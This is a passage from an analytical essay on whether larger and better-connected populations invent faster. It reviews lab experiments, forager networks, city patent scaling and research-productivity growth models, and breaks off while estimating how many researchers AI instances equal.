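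The evidence for a threshold is weak. People in Colombia were managing plants more than 11,000 years ago and making pottery nearly 7,000 years ago, long before activity accelerated. The claim that inventions clustered therefore depends on the other two technologies, one with seven dates and the other with only four. Metalworking had also begun earlier in the Andes to the south, so people in Colombia may have learned it from others. The statistical model assumed in advance that growth changed about 3,500 years ago, give or take a few centuries, so it was unlikely to identify a much earlier or later date.

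Fajardo and colleagues infer that people became better connected or used their sites more intensively at that point. They do not think that the population itself grew quickly then, because the largest increases in settlements began only about 2,000 years ago. If they are right, metalworking arrived well before the main growth in population, which counts against a simple effect of census population. Effective population could still have mattered, but the study has no separate measure of how much people learned from one another.

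### Experiments with groups of different sizes

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how many people can learn from one another, so better technology cannot have caused the larger group size. Many experiments use a chain of short "generations", in which each participant sees what the previous generation made and tries to improve on it.

Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen (2010) asked participants to make paper planes that flew as far as possible, and found no benefit from larger groups. The next few experiments gave the theory more support. Marius Kempe and Alex Mesoudi (2014) gave jigsaw puzzles to 80 people in ten chains. Each generation consisted of either one person, who saw one unfinished puzzle from the generation before, or three people, who saw three. The number of pieces in place rose over the generations in the chains of three but not in the chains of one.

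Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014) asked people to reproduce a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. Participants were arranged in ten generations of five and learned either from one person in the previous generation or from all five. By the last generation, the least skilled participant with five teachers did better than the most skilled participant with one. In a second experiment, the first generation learned to tie difficult climbing knots and passed the skill on, and more of it was lost when people had only one teacher.

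Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) studied the loss of skills in a computer game with 366 players in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The players saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. A well-made net brought in more food, but it was easier to get wrong. Henrich and colleagues report that small groups were much more likely to fall back on the arrowhead and permanently lose the ability to use the net. Henrich thinks something similar happened in Tasmania.

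The largest of these experiments gave the opposite result. Fay and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, again used paper planes, with 543 participants who could learn from one, two or four people in the previous generation. Flight distances improved over the generations when participants could learn from one person, but not when they could learn from two or four. People who made repeated attempts alone improved about as much as the chains in which each participant could learn from one person, so trial and error may have mattered more than copying.

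### When more people to copy helps

Henrich and colleagues attribute the 2010 result to how easy the task was. Most adults can fold a reasonable paper plane after looking at one example, so they gain little from seeing three more. Image editing and tying climbing knots involve many steps, and a learner who misses one may pick it up from another teacher. This plausibly explains why an easy task showed no benefit, but not why participants in the later experiment did worse with more people to copy.

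Fay and colleagues' results suggest that the process failed at the copying stage. As Henrich's model predicts, larger groups produced more varied planes, and their best planes were better. But participants did not reliably copy the best planes. An exploratory analysis indicated that they may have had too many designs to keep in mind. In Henrich's formula, a larger group can make slower progress if p, the share of learners who copy the best person, falls as N rises.

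People find it easier to choose whom to learn from when they can see how well others have done. According to Henrich and colleagues, participants in the experiments where larger groups did better were given information about others' success and tended to learn from the most successful. Outside the laboratory, success is sometimes just as obvious, as when a hunter brings home more meat than anyone else. It is much harder to tell which of several healers has the best remedy, or which of ten slightly different bows is best on average.

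The tasks also differ in whether people can combine what they see. Someone who sees three unfinished jigsaws can copy the sky from one and the trees from another, but combining two good paper planes can produce a bad one, because the wings of one may not suit the nose of the other. Adding people should therefore help most when the task is hard, when learners can recognise good work, and when they can combine parts of different solutions. This explanation is fitted to a handful of results, and no one has tested it by varying all three conditions in a single experiment.

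The experiments also cover a very small range of sizes. The largest groups had 16 members, and in several cases "population size" meant the number of people whose work a participant could see. By Henrich's equation, increasing the number from one to five raises the expected best result by 1.6β, and increasing it from two to 16 raises it by 2.1β, the same as going from 1,000 to 8,000. These last two steps are equal only if the equation holds, so the experiments cannot show whether another 7,000 people would help a society of 1,000.

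The favourable experiments are also better evidence about keeping skills than about developing them. *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that Derex and colleagues tested whether groups maintained a complex technology, not whether technology became more complex. Andersson and Read also note that a badly made tool may be a simpler one, so experimenters can mistake a loss of skill for a loss of complexity.

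### What the people in a group already know

Models of cultural evolution often treat inventions as random variations, so that a larger group mainly makes more guesses. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, tested how much it matters that people have some idea of what might work. In their online game, 1,243 people combined items to make new ones, either alone or in groups of six who could look at one another's discoveries. Players began with six items and could discover up to 178 more, but only a few combinations worked. Even ten items can be combined in 285 ways, using one, two or three at a time.

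About half the participants saw pictures of familiar things, such as stones and branches. The others played by the same rules but saw abstract symbols, so they could not guess that a sharp stone and a stick might make an axe. Groups with familiar pictures discovered about 1.7 times as many different items as groups with symbols. Groups with symbols did no better than computer players that combined items at random, even though their members could copy one another.

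When the pictures were familiar, people in groups made about 40 per cent more discoveries each than people who played alone. In groups that copied more, familiar pictures also made a larger difference to the number of different items found. Yaman and colleagues obtained a similar result in simulations, where a population that could both copy and learn which items tend to go together found about twice as many items as one that could only copy. Each copied discovery also improved the copier's guesses about what to try next.

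The experiment shows that groups of equal size can differ greatly in how much they invent because of what their members already know. In the idea production equation, much of that knowledge belongs to A, the existing level of technology, rather than to L, because people learned from earlier generations what stones and sticks are good for. All the groups had six members, so the experiment does not show whether sixty people would discover more than six.

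## Connectedness and why equal numbers can invent unequally

Groups of equal size can also differ in who learns from whom. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, argue that inventions come from a network of people who learn from one another and don't require a heroic genius, just as a thought doesn't require one particular neuron. In their account, this network, or collective brain, produces inventions faster when people can learn from more others, copy more faithfully, and get more varied results from their copying.

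### Links, fidelity and variation

Henrich's model of skill loss includes each of these. N is the number of people within a learner's reach, faithful copying means a low α, and varied results mean a high β. Slightly more variation can make up for a large loss of learners, as can slightly better teaching. If β rises by 10 per cent, a craft with α/β at 8 needs about 810 learners instead of 1,670.

Muthukrishna and Henrich think that teaching, long childhoods, writing and printing have all made copying more faithful. Techniques also become easier to copy as people simplify the steps. Variation depends partly on how much a society tolerates people who do things differently. In a comparison of 68 countries that they cite, countries where people disagreed more about values and beliefs were more innovative. This is only a correlation, and innovative countries may leave people freer to disagree.

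More variation also means more failures, so it helps only if later learners copy the few improvements. The participants who folded paper planes often failed to copy them.

### Where inventions come from

Muthukrishna and Henrich attribute most inventions to luck, small improvements and the recombination of existing ideas. One of their examples of luck is the hard, vulcanised rubber used in tyres. Charles Goodyear accidentally touched some rubber to a hot stove and saw it toughen instead of melting. He recognised the value of this because he had visited the Roxbury India Rubber Company and knew that its products spoiled.

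The history of the invention also supports their view. Goodyear had mixed sulphur into the rubber, which he learned to do from another inventor, Nathaniel Hayward, so the accident combined Hayward's idea with heat. Goodyear then had to find out how much heat to use and for how long. In England, Thomas Hancock worked out the process after seeing samples of the new rubber. But Goodyear had also spent about five years on the problem, despite being deep in debt. The case shows that luck and other people's ideas were necessary, but it doesn't show that anyone in his position would have succeeded.

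The evidence is weaker for inventions in general. Muthukrishna and Henrich list ten famous accidental discoveries and inventions, including penicillin, Teflon and the microwave oven, but such a list can't show what share of all inventions were accidental, which they acknowledge nobody has measured. As evidence of small improvements, they point out that at least 22 people had made incandescent lamps before Edison and Swan.

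The evidence for recombination includes discoveries that several people made at about the same time. Scheele, Priestley and Lavoisier all discovered oxygen. Darwin and Wallace, who each arrived at natural selection, had both read Malthus and Robert Chambers's book on the natural history of creation, and both had travelled among islands. Such coincidences are to be expected if people with similar knowledge and experience tend to have the same ideas. But this tendency also limits how much a larger population adds. Three chemists who independently discover oxygen add only one discovery, and in the idea production equation such duplication lowers λ. Additional people should contribute more if they know different things.

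### Counting combinations

People can form n(n − 1)/2 pairs from n ideas, counting each pair once, so ten ideas give 45 pairs. (Simon's formula, m(m − 1), counts each pair twice.) Suppose two groups with ten ideas each begin to share everything they know.

| Ideas in common | Different ideas in total | Pairs before contact | Pairs after contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 90 | 190 |
| Five | 15 | 80 | 105 |
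| All ten | 10 | 45 | 45 |

If the groups share no ideas, contact more than doubles the number of pairs, because each of the first group's ideas can now combine with each of the second group's. If they have the same ten ideas, contact adds no pairs.

Having more pairs of ideas does not immediately produce more inventions, because people have to try the pairs first. Suppose each group can try nine pairs a year. Separately, each group runs out of its 45 pairs after five years. Together they still try 18 pairs a year in total, but they have 190 pairs, which last more than ten years. Connected groups gain sooner if they can guess which pairs are promising, because they have more to choose from. Even groups with identical ideas gain a little from contact, since they can divide the 45 pairs between them instead of each trying them all.

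People also have to discard the combinations that don't work. Winters and Charbonneau (2025) simulated societies whose technology and problems are both strings of ones and zeros in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*. The better the two strings match, the more resources a society has for further change, while a poor match uses resources up. With both strings 20 digits long, a 75 per cent match brings in 15 units of resources and uses up 5. A 40 per cent match brings in 8 and uses up 12, so the society can't continue.

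The vast majority of simulated societies ran out of resources. Technology kept growing only when new problems kept appearing and people were selective enough about which changes they adopted. How rare such sustained growth is in reality depends on the costs, which Winters and Charbonneau had to assume. Their model also does not include population size, so it gives a reason not to treat recombination as automatic, but it is not evidence about the effect of population size.

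### Why complete connection can hurt

Contact can let people combine more ideas, but when everyone is in contact with everyone else, there can be fewer ideas to combine. People copy success, so when one person finds a good method, everyone who can see it has a reason to adopt it and to stop working on alternatives that are not yet as good. The group then has one well-developed method and no others to combine it with.

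Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this with 144 students in groups of six. Each student had 72 attempts to mix a remedy for an imaginary virus and earned money according to their total score. They mixed three ingredients at a time, and the six starting ingredients allowed 56 mixtures. Two of these mixtures each gave the player a new ingredient, A1 or B1. Mixtures containing A1 led to A2 and then A3, and mixtures containing B1 led to B2 and then B3. To get further, players had to combine A3 with B3.

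In half of the groups, everyone saw all the others' results after every attempt. The other groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 attempts players saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own pair.

| Ingredients discovered | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
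| A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Every group that had both ingredients combined them, and all seven of these groups were partly connected. If connection made no difference, the chance that all seven would be partly connected is about 1 in 440. The fully connected groups did better at first but stopped finding better remedies after only 35 attempts on average. By then, anyone who started on the other path would have scored lower and earned less for a while.

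Separation worked by giving the pairs a chance to take different paths. If each pair is equally likely to take either of the two paths, all three pairs will take the same one in a quarter of groups. This happened in three of the twelve partly connected groups, which therefore had nothing to combine.

However, Derex and Boyd designed the game so that the best remedies required combining both paths. An earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, in which participants searched a map for the most rewarding spot, had the opposite result, with better connected groups doing better. Derex and Boyd explain that those participants could jump anywhere on the map at any time, so a group in a mediocre spot could leave it in one move. In their own game, as in much of technology, people can reach the later steps only through the earlier ones.

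The game also made learning effortless, so small groups never lost a technique by copying it badly. Outside the laboratory, isolation does lead to such losses, so Derex and Boyd expect a moderate amount of contact to work best. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) reached the same conclusion with a computer model. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* describes another model, in which better connected groups became more proficient but had fewer different skills. The change came suddenly, when people had about five links each on average.

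Muthukrishna and Henrich accept that there can be too much contact, but think that human society is still far below that point because real networks are much sparser than laboratory ones. This is plausible for humanity as a whole, but less obvious for a scientific specialty with a few hundred members, who may all read the same papers and go to the same conferences.

### Contact among hunter-gatherers

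Foragers live in small bands but are in contact with many people outside them. Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014), in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, collected interviews about contact among the Ache of Paraguay, who lived in 20 bands, and the Hadza of Tanzania, who lived in 42. Two randomly chosen adults of the same sex had a 5 to 29 per cent chance of interacting in a given year, depending on the kind of interaction. If the years are independent, even a 5 per cent annual chance gives them a 64 per cent chance of at least one interaction in twenty years. The effective population is therefore much larger than the band, though its members are far from fully connected.

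Migliano, Battiston and colleagues (2020), in *Hunter-gatherer multilevel sociality accelerates cumulative cultural evolution*, measured such a network directly by having Agta foragers in the Philippines wear wireless sensors for a month. The sensors recorded every hour who was within three metres of whom. Of all possible pairs among the 53 adults in seven forest camps, 35 per cent had contact. Among the 37 adults in three coastal camps, 69 per cent of pairs did.

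Migliano and colleagues then simulated invention on these networks with a version of Derex and Boyd's game, in which pairs of people combined medicinal plants. They ran each simulation 1,000 times and counted the rounds until someone found a medicine that required both paths.

| Who learns of each discovery | Forest camps (rounds) | Coastal camps (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in a fully connected group | 510 | 699 |
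| Everyone the discoverers had contact with | 177 | 517 |
| Only their close relatives | 61 | 99 |

The real networks needed fewer rounds than fully connected ones in both places, and the difference was larger in the forest, where people had fewer links. Larger single camps also generally needed fewer rounds than smaller ones. But when only relatives shared discoveries, a single camp of 36 people took 169 rounds, while the 37 people in the three coastal camps took 99.

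The simulation models invention on real social networks. Its people copy instantly and perfectly and never forget anything, so restricting what they share does almost no harm, and the most restrictive rule unsurprisingly did best. Each run also ended when the first two people found the final medicine, although it might have taken a long time to reach everyone else under that rule. The simulations therefore show that limited contact can speed up the first discovery, but not that it leaves the population better supplied with medicines.

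Migliano and colleagues also cite a study of the BaYaka of Central Africa, who use 32 medicinal plants. No one in the sample knew all of them. This is better evidence that different people know different things in real forager groups, which recombination requires.

### Showing people what is popular

Variety can shrink even if nobody gains new contacts. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had 1,008 people draw small black-and-white pictures in 128 separate chains. At each of 60 steps, a participant looked at up to twelve of the latest pictures in the chain, chose one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the chain. Participants aimed to make pictures that later participants would choose. In half of the chains, they also saw how often people had already chosen each picture. Each of these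 chains had a matching chain that began with the same picture but did not show this information.

When participants saw the counts, they often built on the most popular pictures, which they almost never did otherwise. The pictures became more alike, and the chains moved away from their starting point more slowly. Participants also made smaller changes, and the odds that they would turn a picture into something fundamentally different were 16 per cent lower. Both conditions had the same number of people and the same pictures available to each, so the difference came from the counts.

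For the first 48 steps, other participants rated pictures from the chains with popularity counts as less attractive and less creative. Over the last twelve steps this difference shrank and may have reversed, though the data are too few to be sure. Gautheron and colleagues suggest that large changes help early and hurt later. If 30 of a design's 100 features are right, a random change to one feature improves the design 70 per cent of the time. Once 90 are right, a random change improves it only 10 per cent of the time, and cautious people do better.

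Pictures are a poor stand-in for technology because they have no measure of performance comparable to an arrow's range. Participants were also trying to please whoever came next, and following popular choices is a natural way to do that. Scientists are in a similar position when they choose topics that others will cite, and they can see each paper's citation count. Engineers who can measure whether an engine uses less fuel have less reason to rely on popularity.

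### Patents in large cities

Cities provide evidence from real inventions. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, found that larger cities produce more patents per person. *Superlinear Scaling for Innovation in Cities* (2008) reports that the number of new patents is proportional to population raised to the power 1.27, so a city with twice as many people has about 2.4 times as many new patents, or 21 per cent more per person. Muthukrishna and Henrich consider this what one would expect if recombination is the main source of inventions.

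Inventive people may also move to large cities. SSTI, an American organisation that promotes regional innovation, describes Richard Florida's argument that a city's reputation for innovation attracts skilled and creative workers. Suppose that one person in 1,000 is an inventor everywhere, so that a city of a million has 1,000 inventors. If another 200 move there from small towns, the city will produce about 20 per cent more patents per person, but the country will produce no more than before. This would look like an effect of city size even though nobody had become more inventive.

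Later estimates of the exponent vary widely. *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing* (2016) gives the British estimates in the table, and *Tomography of scaling* (2019) gives the lower American estimate and the one for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

| Cities | Exponent | Patents per person in a city ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| United States, original estimate | 1.27 | 86% more |
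| United States, later estimate | 1.19 | 55% more |
| OECD countries | 1.29 | 93% more |
| Britain, all cities | 1.13 | 35% more |
| Britain, small cities | 0.99 | 2% fewer |

The British figures have a margin of 0.1 either way, so the small-city figure is compatible with either a modest advantage or a modest disadvantage of size. The OECD figure combines countries with different economies, and *Tomography of scaling* questions whether a single exponent can describe them.

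The result also depends on which places count as cities. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2013) examined England and Wales and found an exponent above 1 when it included every town with at least 10,000 people. With a minimum of 50,000, the data were compatible with patents being proportional to population. The higher minimum leaves fewer places, which makes a real effect harder to detect. It is also possible that large British cities have more patents per person than small towns, but that size makes little difference within either group.

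The exponent of 1.27 isn't independent support for Kremer's estimate of 1.2 for λ, although the two numbers are close. Kremer's λ describes what happens when the whole population of researchers grows. A city can attract inventors from other places and use ideas from all over the world without adding to the number of inventions worldwide. The patent data are good evidence that inventors cluster in large cities, at least in the United States, but much weaker evidence that a larger total population would produce more inventions per person.

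### What a head count leaves out

Predicting how much a population will invent requires knowing who learns from whom, how much people lose in copying, and how many different ideas they have. Suppose 1,000 people live in ten villages with ten ideas each. The number of pairs of ideas that someone could try combining depends on all three of these factors.

| Ideas | Contact between villages | Pairs someone could try |
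|---|---|---|
| The same ten in every village | Any amount | 45 |
| Ten different ones in each village | None | 450 |
| Ten different ones in each village | Yes, but half of the cross-village pairs fail because of bad copying | 2,700 |
| Ten different ones in each village | Yes, with perfect copying | 4,950 |

Every row has a population of 1,000. The situation in the first row is also a worry for AI instances that all run the same model. The last row is not necessarily stable. If the villagers can all see which ten ideas work best, and they adopt those and forget the other ninety, they will be back to 45 pairs of ideas.

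## From more researchers to a lead in technology

In Kremer's simple model, twice as many people improve technology at twice the percentage rate. Around 1990, economists modelling modern growth made the same assumption about professional researchers. In Paul Romer's version, technology grows at the rate δL, where L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. If 100,000 researchers give an economy 2 per cent growth a year, 200,000 give it 4 per cent, and growth stays at 4 per cent as long as the number of researchers stays at 200,000.

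Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrial countries contradicts Romer's equation. After the early 1950s, the number of American scientists and engineers doing research rose more than fivefold. According to the equation, growth should have risen from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent, but it did not rise.

### Jones's correction

Jones proposed that φ is below 1, whereas Romer had set it to exactly 1. If φ is 0, for example, doubling the number of researchers raises growth from 2 to 4 per cent at first, but growth has fallen back to 2 per cent by the time technology has doubled. The additional researchers permanently raise the level of technology but only temporarily raise its growth rate.

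If φ is below 1, growth can stay constant only if research effort keeps growing. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, points out that this need not conflict with Kremer's evidence, since the population record before the twentieth century also fits a φ below 1. In that period, better technology also increased the population, which kept growth accelerating.

Research effort can grow faster than population for a time if a larger share of people become researchers. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, found that this share tripled in the United States between 1950 and 1993. The share can't keep rising forever. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, estimates that American growth has been well above its sustainable rate for over fifty years because of the rising research share, more schooling and a better allocation of workers and capital. If so, growth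 in the leading economies could slow.

Several economists tried to keep Romer's equation by supposing that a larger economy makes more kinds of products. If 1,000 researchers work on ten products and the economy doubles, 2,000 researchers work on twenty. Each product still has 100 researchers and improves at the same rate. Jones objects that this works only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. If it rises more slowly, the number of researchers per product keeps growing and growth accelerates again. If it rises faster, the number of researchers per product keeps falling, and in the long run growth again depends on population growth. Jones's objection is a good reason to doubt the models, though some tests on American data have favoured them over his own.

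### How much research it takes to keep growing

If those models are right, researchers who work on a single product should be as productive as ever. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, checked this for several products. They divided the percentage growth of each product's performance by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. To count researchers, they divided firms' research spending by wages, so less able people, who presumably earn less, count for less.

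Their best-known case is the computer chip. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend that engineers call Moore's Law. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18. It also fell in crop breeding, and in research on heart disease and cancers it fell by factors of 1.2 to 25. Across the American economy, it fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

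These figures give an estimate of the ratio (1 − φ)/λ, but not of λ and φ separately. In the condition for steady growth that Kremer used, λ times the growth rate of research effort equals 1 − φ times the growth rate of technology. Effort that doubles every 13 years grows by about 5.3 per cent a year. If technology grows by 1.8 per cent a year, close to what Kremer assumed, the ratio is about 3. If λ is 1, φ is about −2, and the economy needs eight times as many researchers to keep the same growth rate each time technology doubles. A λ of 0.5 with a φ of −0.5 fits these figures equally well, as does a λ of 0.2 with a φ of 0.4.

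### Objections to the measure

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the result depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, a researcher in 2014 had about 64,000 times as many ideas as one in 1971. Both descriptions fit the same data. For chips, (1 − φ)/λ is about 0.2, so if λ is 1, φ is about 0.8. Each researcher then adds more transistors than before but raises the total by a smaller percentage. The choice of unit therefore affects whether ideas count as getting harder to find, but not the value of φ.

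The units also differ between cases. Bloom and colleagues measured medical progress in years of life saved because life expectancy has risen by steady amounts, not steady percentages. Crop yields have also risen by steady amounts, but for crops they used percentages. Guzey and colleagues argue that if economists choose whichever unit makes output look constant, the measured change in research productivity depends only on the number of researchers. In a reply printed with the critique, Bloom and colleagues say these cases strengthen their conclusion, because if it takes exponentially growing effort just to add steady amounts, it must take even more to add steady percentages. This is a good answer as long as the question is about constant percentage growth.

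Bloom and colleagues measured technology in the whole economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. This is a poor measure of technology. It fell by about 2 per cent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields by 16 per cent and life expectancy by 2.6 years. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. It also misses most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia.

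However, if growth in the 1930s was measured correctly, measurement error could explain the whole decline only if true growth in the 2000s was 41 times the measured rate. A measured 1 per cent a year would really be 41 per cent. Even if true growth was three times the measured rate, research productivity still fell by a factor of about 14.

Guzey and colleagues also show that the 18-fold increase in researchers for chips is a rough figure. It fell to 8-fold when Bloom and colleagues left out research unrelated to semiconductors. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining research was for other uses, such as solar cells, that the typical researcher had become a quarter as productive because the most talented people had gone into software, and that ageing companies had made research twice as hard. On these assumptions, it took half as many comparable researchers in 2014 as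 in 1971. Only the reduction to 8-fold rests on data about the firms, and Guzey and colleagues think it very unlikely that the number needed has stayed constant.

A deeper problem is that case studies of old products can't show on their own that φ is low for technology in general, because existing products may get harder to improve while new fields open up. For example, people ran out of ways to improve the horse-drawn cart, and then they built cars. Bloom and colleagues accept that this can happen, so they also studied the whole economy.

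The cause of the decline is also uncertain. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* disputes that ideas have become harder to find, and Guzey and colleagues suspect that scientific institutions have become worse. In the equation, worse institutions lower θ, whereas harder ideas mean a lower φ. If θ has fallen, the true φ is higher than −2, and a large society could get further ahead of a small one. But few people now defend Romer's original assumption. In a 2018 interview quoted by Guzey and colleagues, Romer himself said that growth models need some kind of diminishing returns.

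### How much faster the larger society advances

The idea production equation also shows how far two isolated societies would drift apart. Suppose that they start with the same technology, A₀, and never learn anything from each other. The smaller has L researchers and the larger has R times as many, and these numbers stay constant. Researchers in both societies are equally talented and work under equally good institutions, so θ is the same. Neither society is short of anything else that research requires. For any φ other than 1, solving the equation gives

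A^(1−φ) = A₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ) θ L^λ t

The time a society needs to reach some higher level A₁ is therefore

t = [A₁^(1−φ) − A₀^(1−φ)] / [(1−φ) θ L^λ]

Everything here except L is the same for both societies. With R times as many researchers, the larger one reaches any given level of technology in 1/R^λ of the time. This is true for any value of φ, including 1, because both societies have to find the same ideas, however hard they are, and the larger one works R^λ times as fast at each level.

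A society's *speed-up* is the number of years of progress at the old rate that it makes in one calendar year. If we take the smaller society's rate of progress as the old rate, the larger society's speed-up is R^λ. The table shows how long the larger society takes to make the progress that the smaller one makes in its first hundred years.

| λ | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many researchers |
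|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 years | 9 days |
| 1 | 10 years | 0.1 years (about 5 weeks) |
| 0.5 | 32 years | 3 years |
| 0.2 | 63 years | 25 years |

With a λ of 0.2, a society with a thousand times as many researchers advances only four times as fast. After 25 years, it has the technology that the smaller society will have after 100, so the smaller society is 75 years behind. After 50 years, the smaller society is 150 years behind. The gap in years keeps widening for as long as the societies remain apart.

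### How large the gap becomes

Measured by level, the gap behaves differently. If φ is below 1, the starting level A₀ matters less and less as time passes, and the ratio of the larger society's technology to the smaller one's approaches

R^(λ/(1−φ))

With Kremer's values (λ = 6/5 and φ = 2/5), the exponent is 2, so a society with ten times as many researchers as another would eventually have 100 times the technology. With λ = 1 and φ = −2, the exponent is 1/3, and the larger society would eventually have only about 2.2 times the technology. The next table shows how the ratio develops if the smaller society's technology initially improves by 1 per cent a year.

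| Years apart | λ = 1, φ = −2 | λ = 6/5, φ = 2/5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 12 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 79 |
| Eventually | 2.2 | 100 |

The ratio stops growing because the leader has to work on harder ideas while the follower is still finding the easier ones. If φ were exactly 1, as Romer assumed, ideas would not get harder in this sense and the ratio would grow forever. If λ were also 1, the larger society's technology would grow by 10 per cent a year and the smaller society's by 1 per cent, and after a century the larger society's technology would be about 8,000 times as advanced as the smaller one's.

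Jones's 1998 paper contains a similar result for economies with growing populations. When λ is 1, income per person is proportional to population raised to the power σ/(1−φ), where σ measures how strongly technology raises output. If the populations of two isolated economies grew at the same rate, the ratio of their incomes per person would therefore also settle at a constant.

The American data do not determine λ and φ individually, but the eventual ratio depends only on the exponent λ/(1−φ), which is about 1/3 for all three pairs of values that fit the data. Kremer's exponent is six times as high because he used the growth of the whole population, not of research effort. For estimating what additional researchers would achieve, 1/3 is the better value, though it could be too low. If technology has always grown twice as fast as the statistics show, the exponent is about 2/3, and ten times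 as many researchers eventually produce nearly five times the technology.

The ratio also depends on what A measures. For chips, the same calculation gives an exponent of about 5, so a society with ten times as many chip researchers would eventually fit more than 100,000 times as many transistors on a chip, but its computers wouldn't necessarily be 100,000 times as useful. The speed-up doesn't depend on this choice, because the year in which a society first makes a certain chip is the same whether A measures transistor counts or economic value.

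### What is known about λ

To calculate the speed-up, unlike the eventual ratio, you need to know λ itself. There are good reasons to think that λ is below 1, partly because researchers duplicate each other's work. Suppose that 100 ideas are within reach and each researcher picks one at random and finds it. Ten researchers find about ten ideas, 100 find about 63, and 1,000 find all 100. Researchers can reduce duplication by dividing the work among themselves, but rivals often keep their projects secret.

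Another is that some experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones. A chemist can't test a drug on patients before finding out whether it poisons mice. Suppose a research programme would take one team 100 years. Any number of teams can share 90 years of this work, but the other ten consist of steps that must be done in order. Ten teams would need 19 years, and 1,000 teams would need just over ten. Going from one team to ten is then equivalent to a λ of 0.72, but going from one to 1,000 is equivalent to a λ of 0.33. If much research is like this, no single λ holds for all values of R, and an estimate from small increases in research effort will exaggerate the effect of a very large increase.

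Estimates of λ vary widely. Kremer's calculation gave 1.2, and Jones used 0.75 in his simulation of the industrial revolution. When economists pooled the published regressions of new knowledge on research effort, the average was about 0.2. With 1,000 times as many researchers, a century of progress would take nine days if λ were 1.2 and 25 years if it were 0.2.

The average of 0.2 is not reliable either. The pooled studies disagree, and there are signs that journals favored some results over others. The estimates are higher when economists measure research by the number of workers and when they allow for links between countries. Allowing for links plausibly raises the estimates because a country that uses foreign ideas can produce new knowledge with few researchers of its own, which makes its researchers seem to matter less than they would in isolation.

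λ may also look too low because a profession may have to recruit less able people as it grows. Guzey and colleagues cite studies of mathematically gifted American children in which those in the top 0.25 per cent were about six times as likely to obtain a patent later as those between the top 0.75 and 1 per cent. If a profession doubles in size by adding weaker researchers, its output will less than double even if no work is duplicated. This would not apply to two societies with the same mix of talent, because the larger one would also have R times as many of the most gifted people. λ could be higher than 0.2 for that comparison. But nobody has observed two otherwise identical societies where one had 1,000 times as many researchers, so any value for that case is an extrapolation.

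### Unequal productivity and scarce equipment

If λ is low, small differences in talent or institutions can outweigh large differences in population. With λ at 0.2, Europeans in 1800 could have made up for China's larger population by being about 12 per cent more productive at research, but with λ at 1 they would have needed to be 80 per cent more productive.

A shortage of equipment has a similar effect to a low λ. Suppose that researchers and laboratories contribute equally to research, so that doubling both doubles output, but doubling only one raises it by 41 per cent. A society with 1,000 times as many researchers and no more laboratories would produce only 32 times as much research, as if λ were 0.5. If some experiments need equipment that has no substitute, the additional researchers will achieve even less.

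Both formulas also require complete isolation. A follower that can copy the leader's techniques does not have to rediscover them, so it may catch up in far less time than its own research would take.

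## How many researchers a population of AI instances amounts to

To calculate the speed-up from AI, you need to know how many human researchers the AI instances are equivalent to. The number of instances that can run at once is easier to estimate, because it is the available computing power divided by what one instance needs. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who expects that the chips used to train a model will later be able to run millions of instances of it. Converting a number of instances into a number of researchers requires further assumptions about how fast the instances work, for how many hours and how well.

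### From chips to workers

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* calculates how much text OpenAI could generate a day in autumn 2025, when its main model was GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a standard AI chip) for running its models. Such chips rarely work at more than 30 per cent of their maximum speed, so together they performed about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations to produce one token, a piece of text that is on average a little shorter than a word. OpenAI could therefore generate roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

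Epoch AI checked this estimate against usage. People sent ChatGPT about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus 25% for other companies' software, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

The next step is to decide how many tokens equal a day's work by one person, for which Epoch AI used two methods.

| What counts as one person's working day | Tokens | Workers that 19 trillion tokens replace |
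|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of thinking at 380 words a minute | 240,000 | 80 million |
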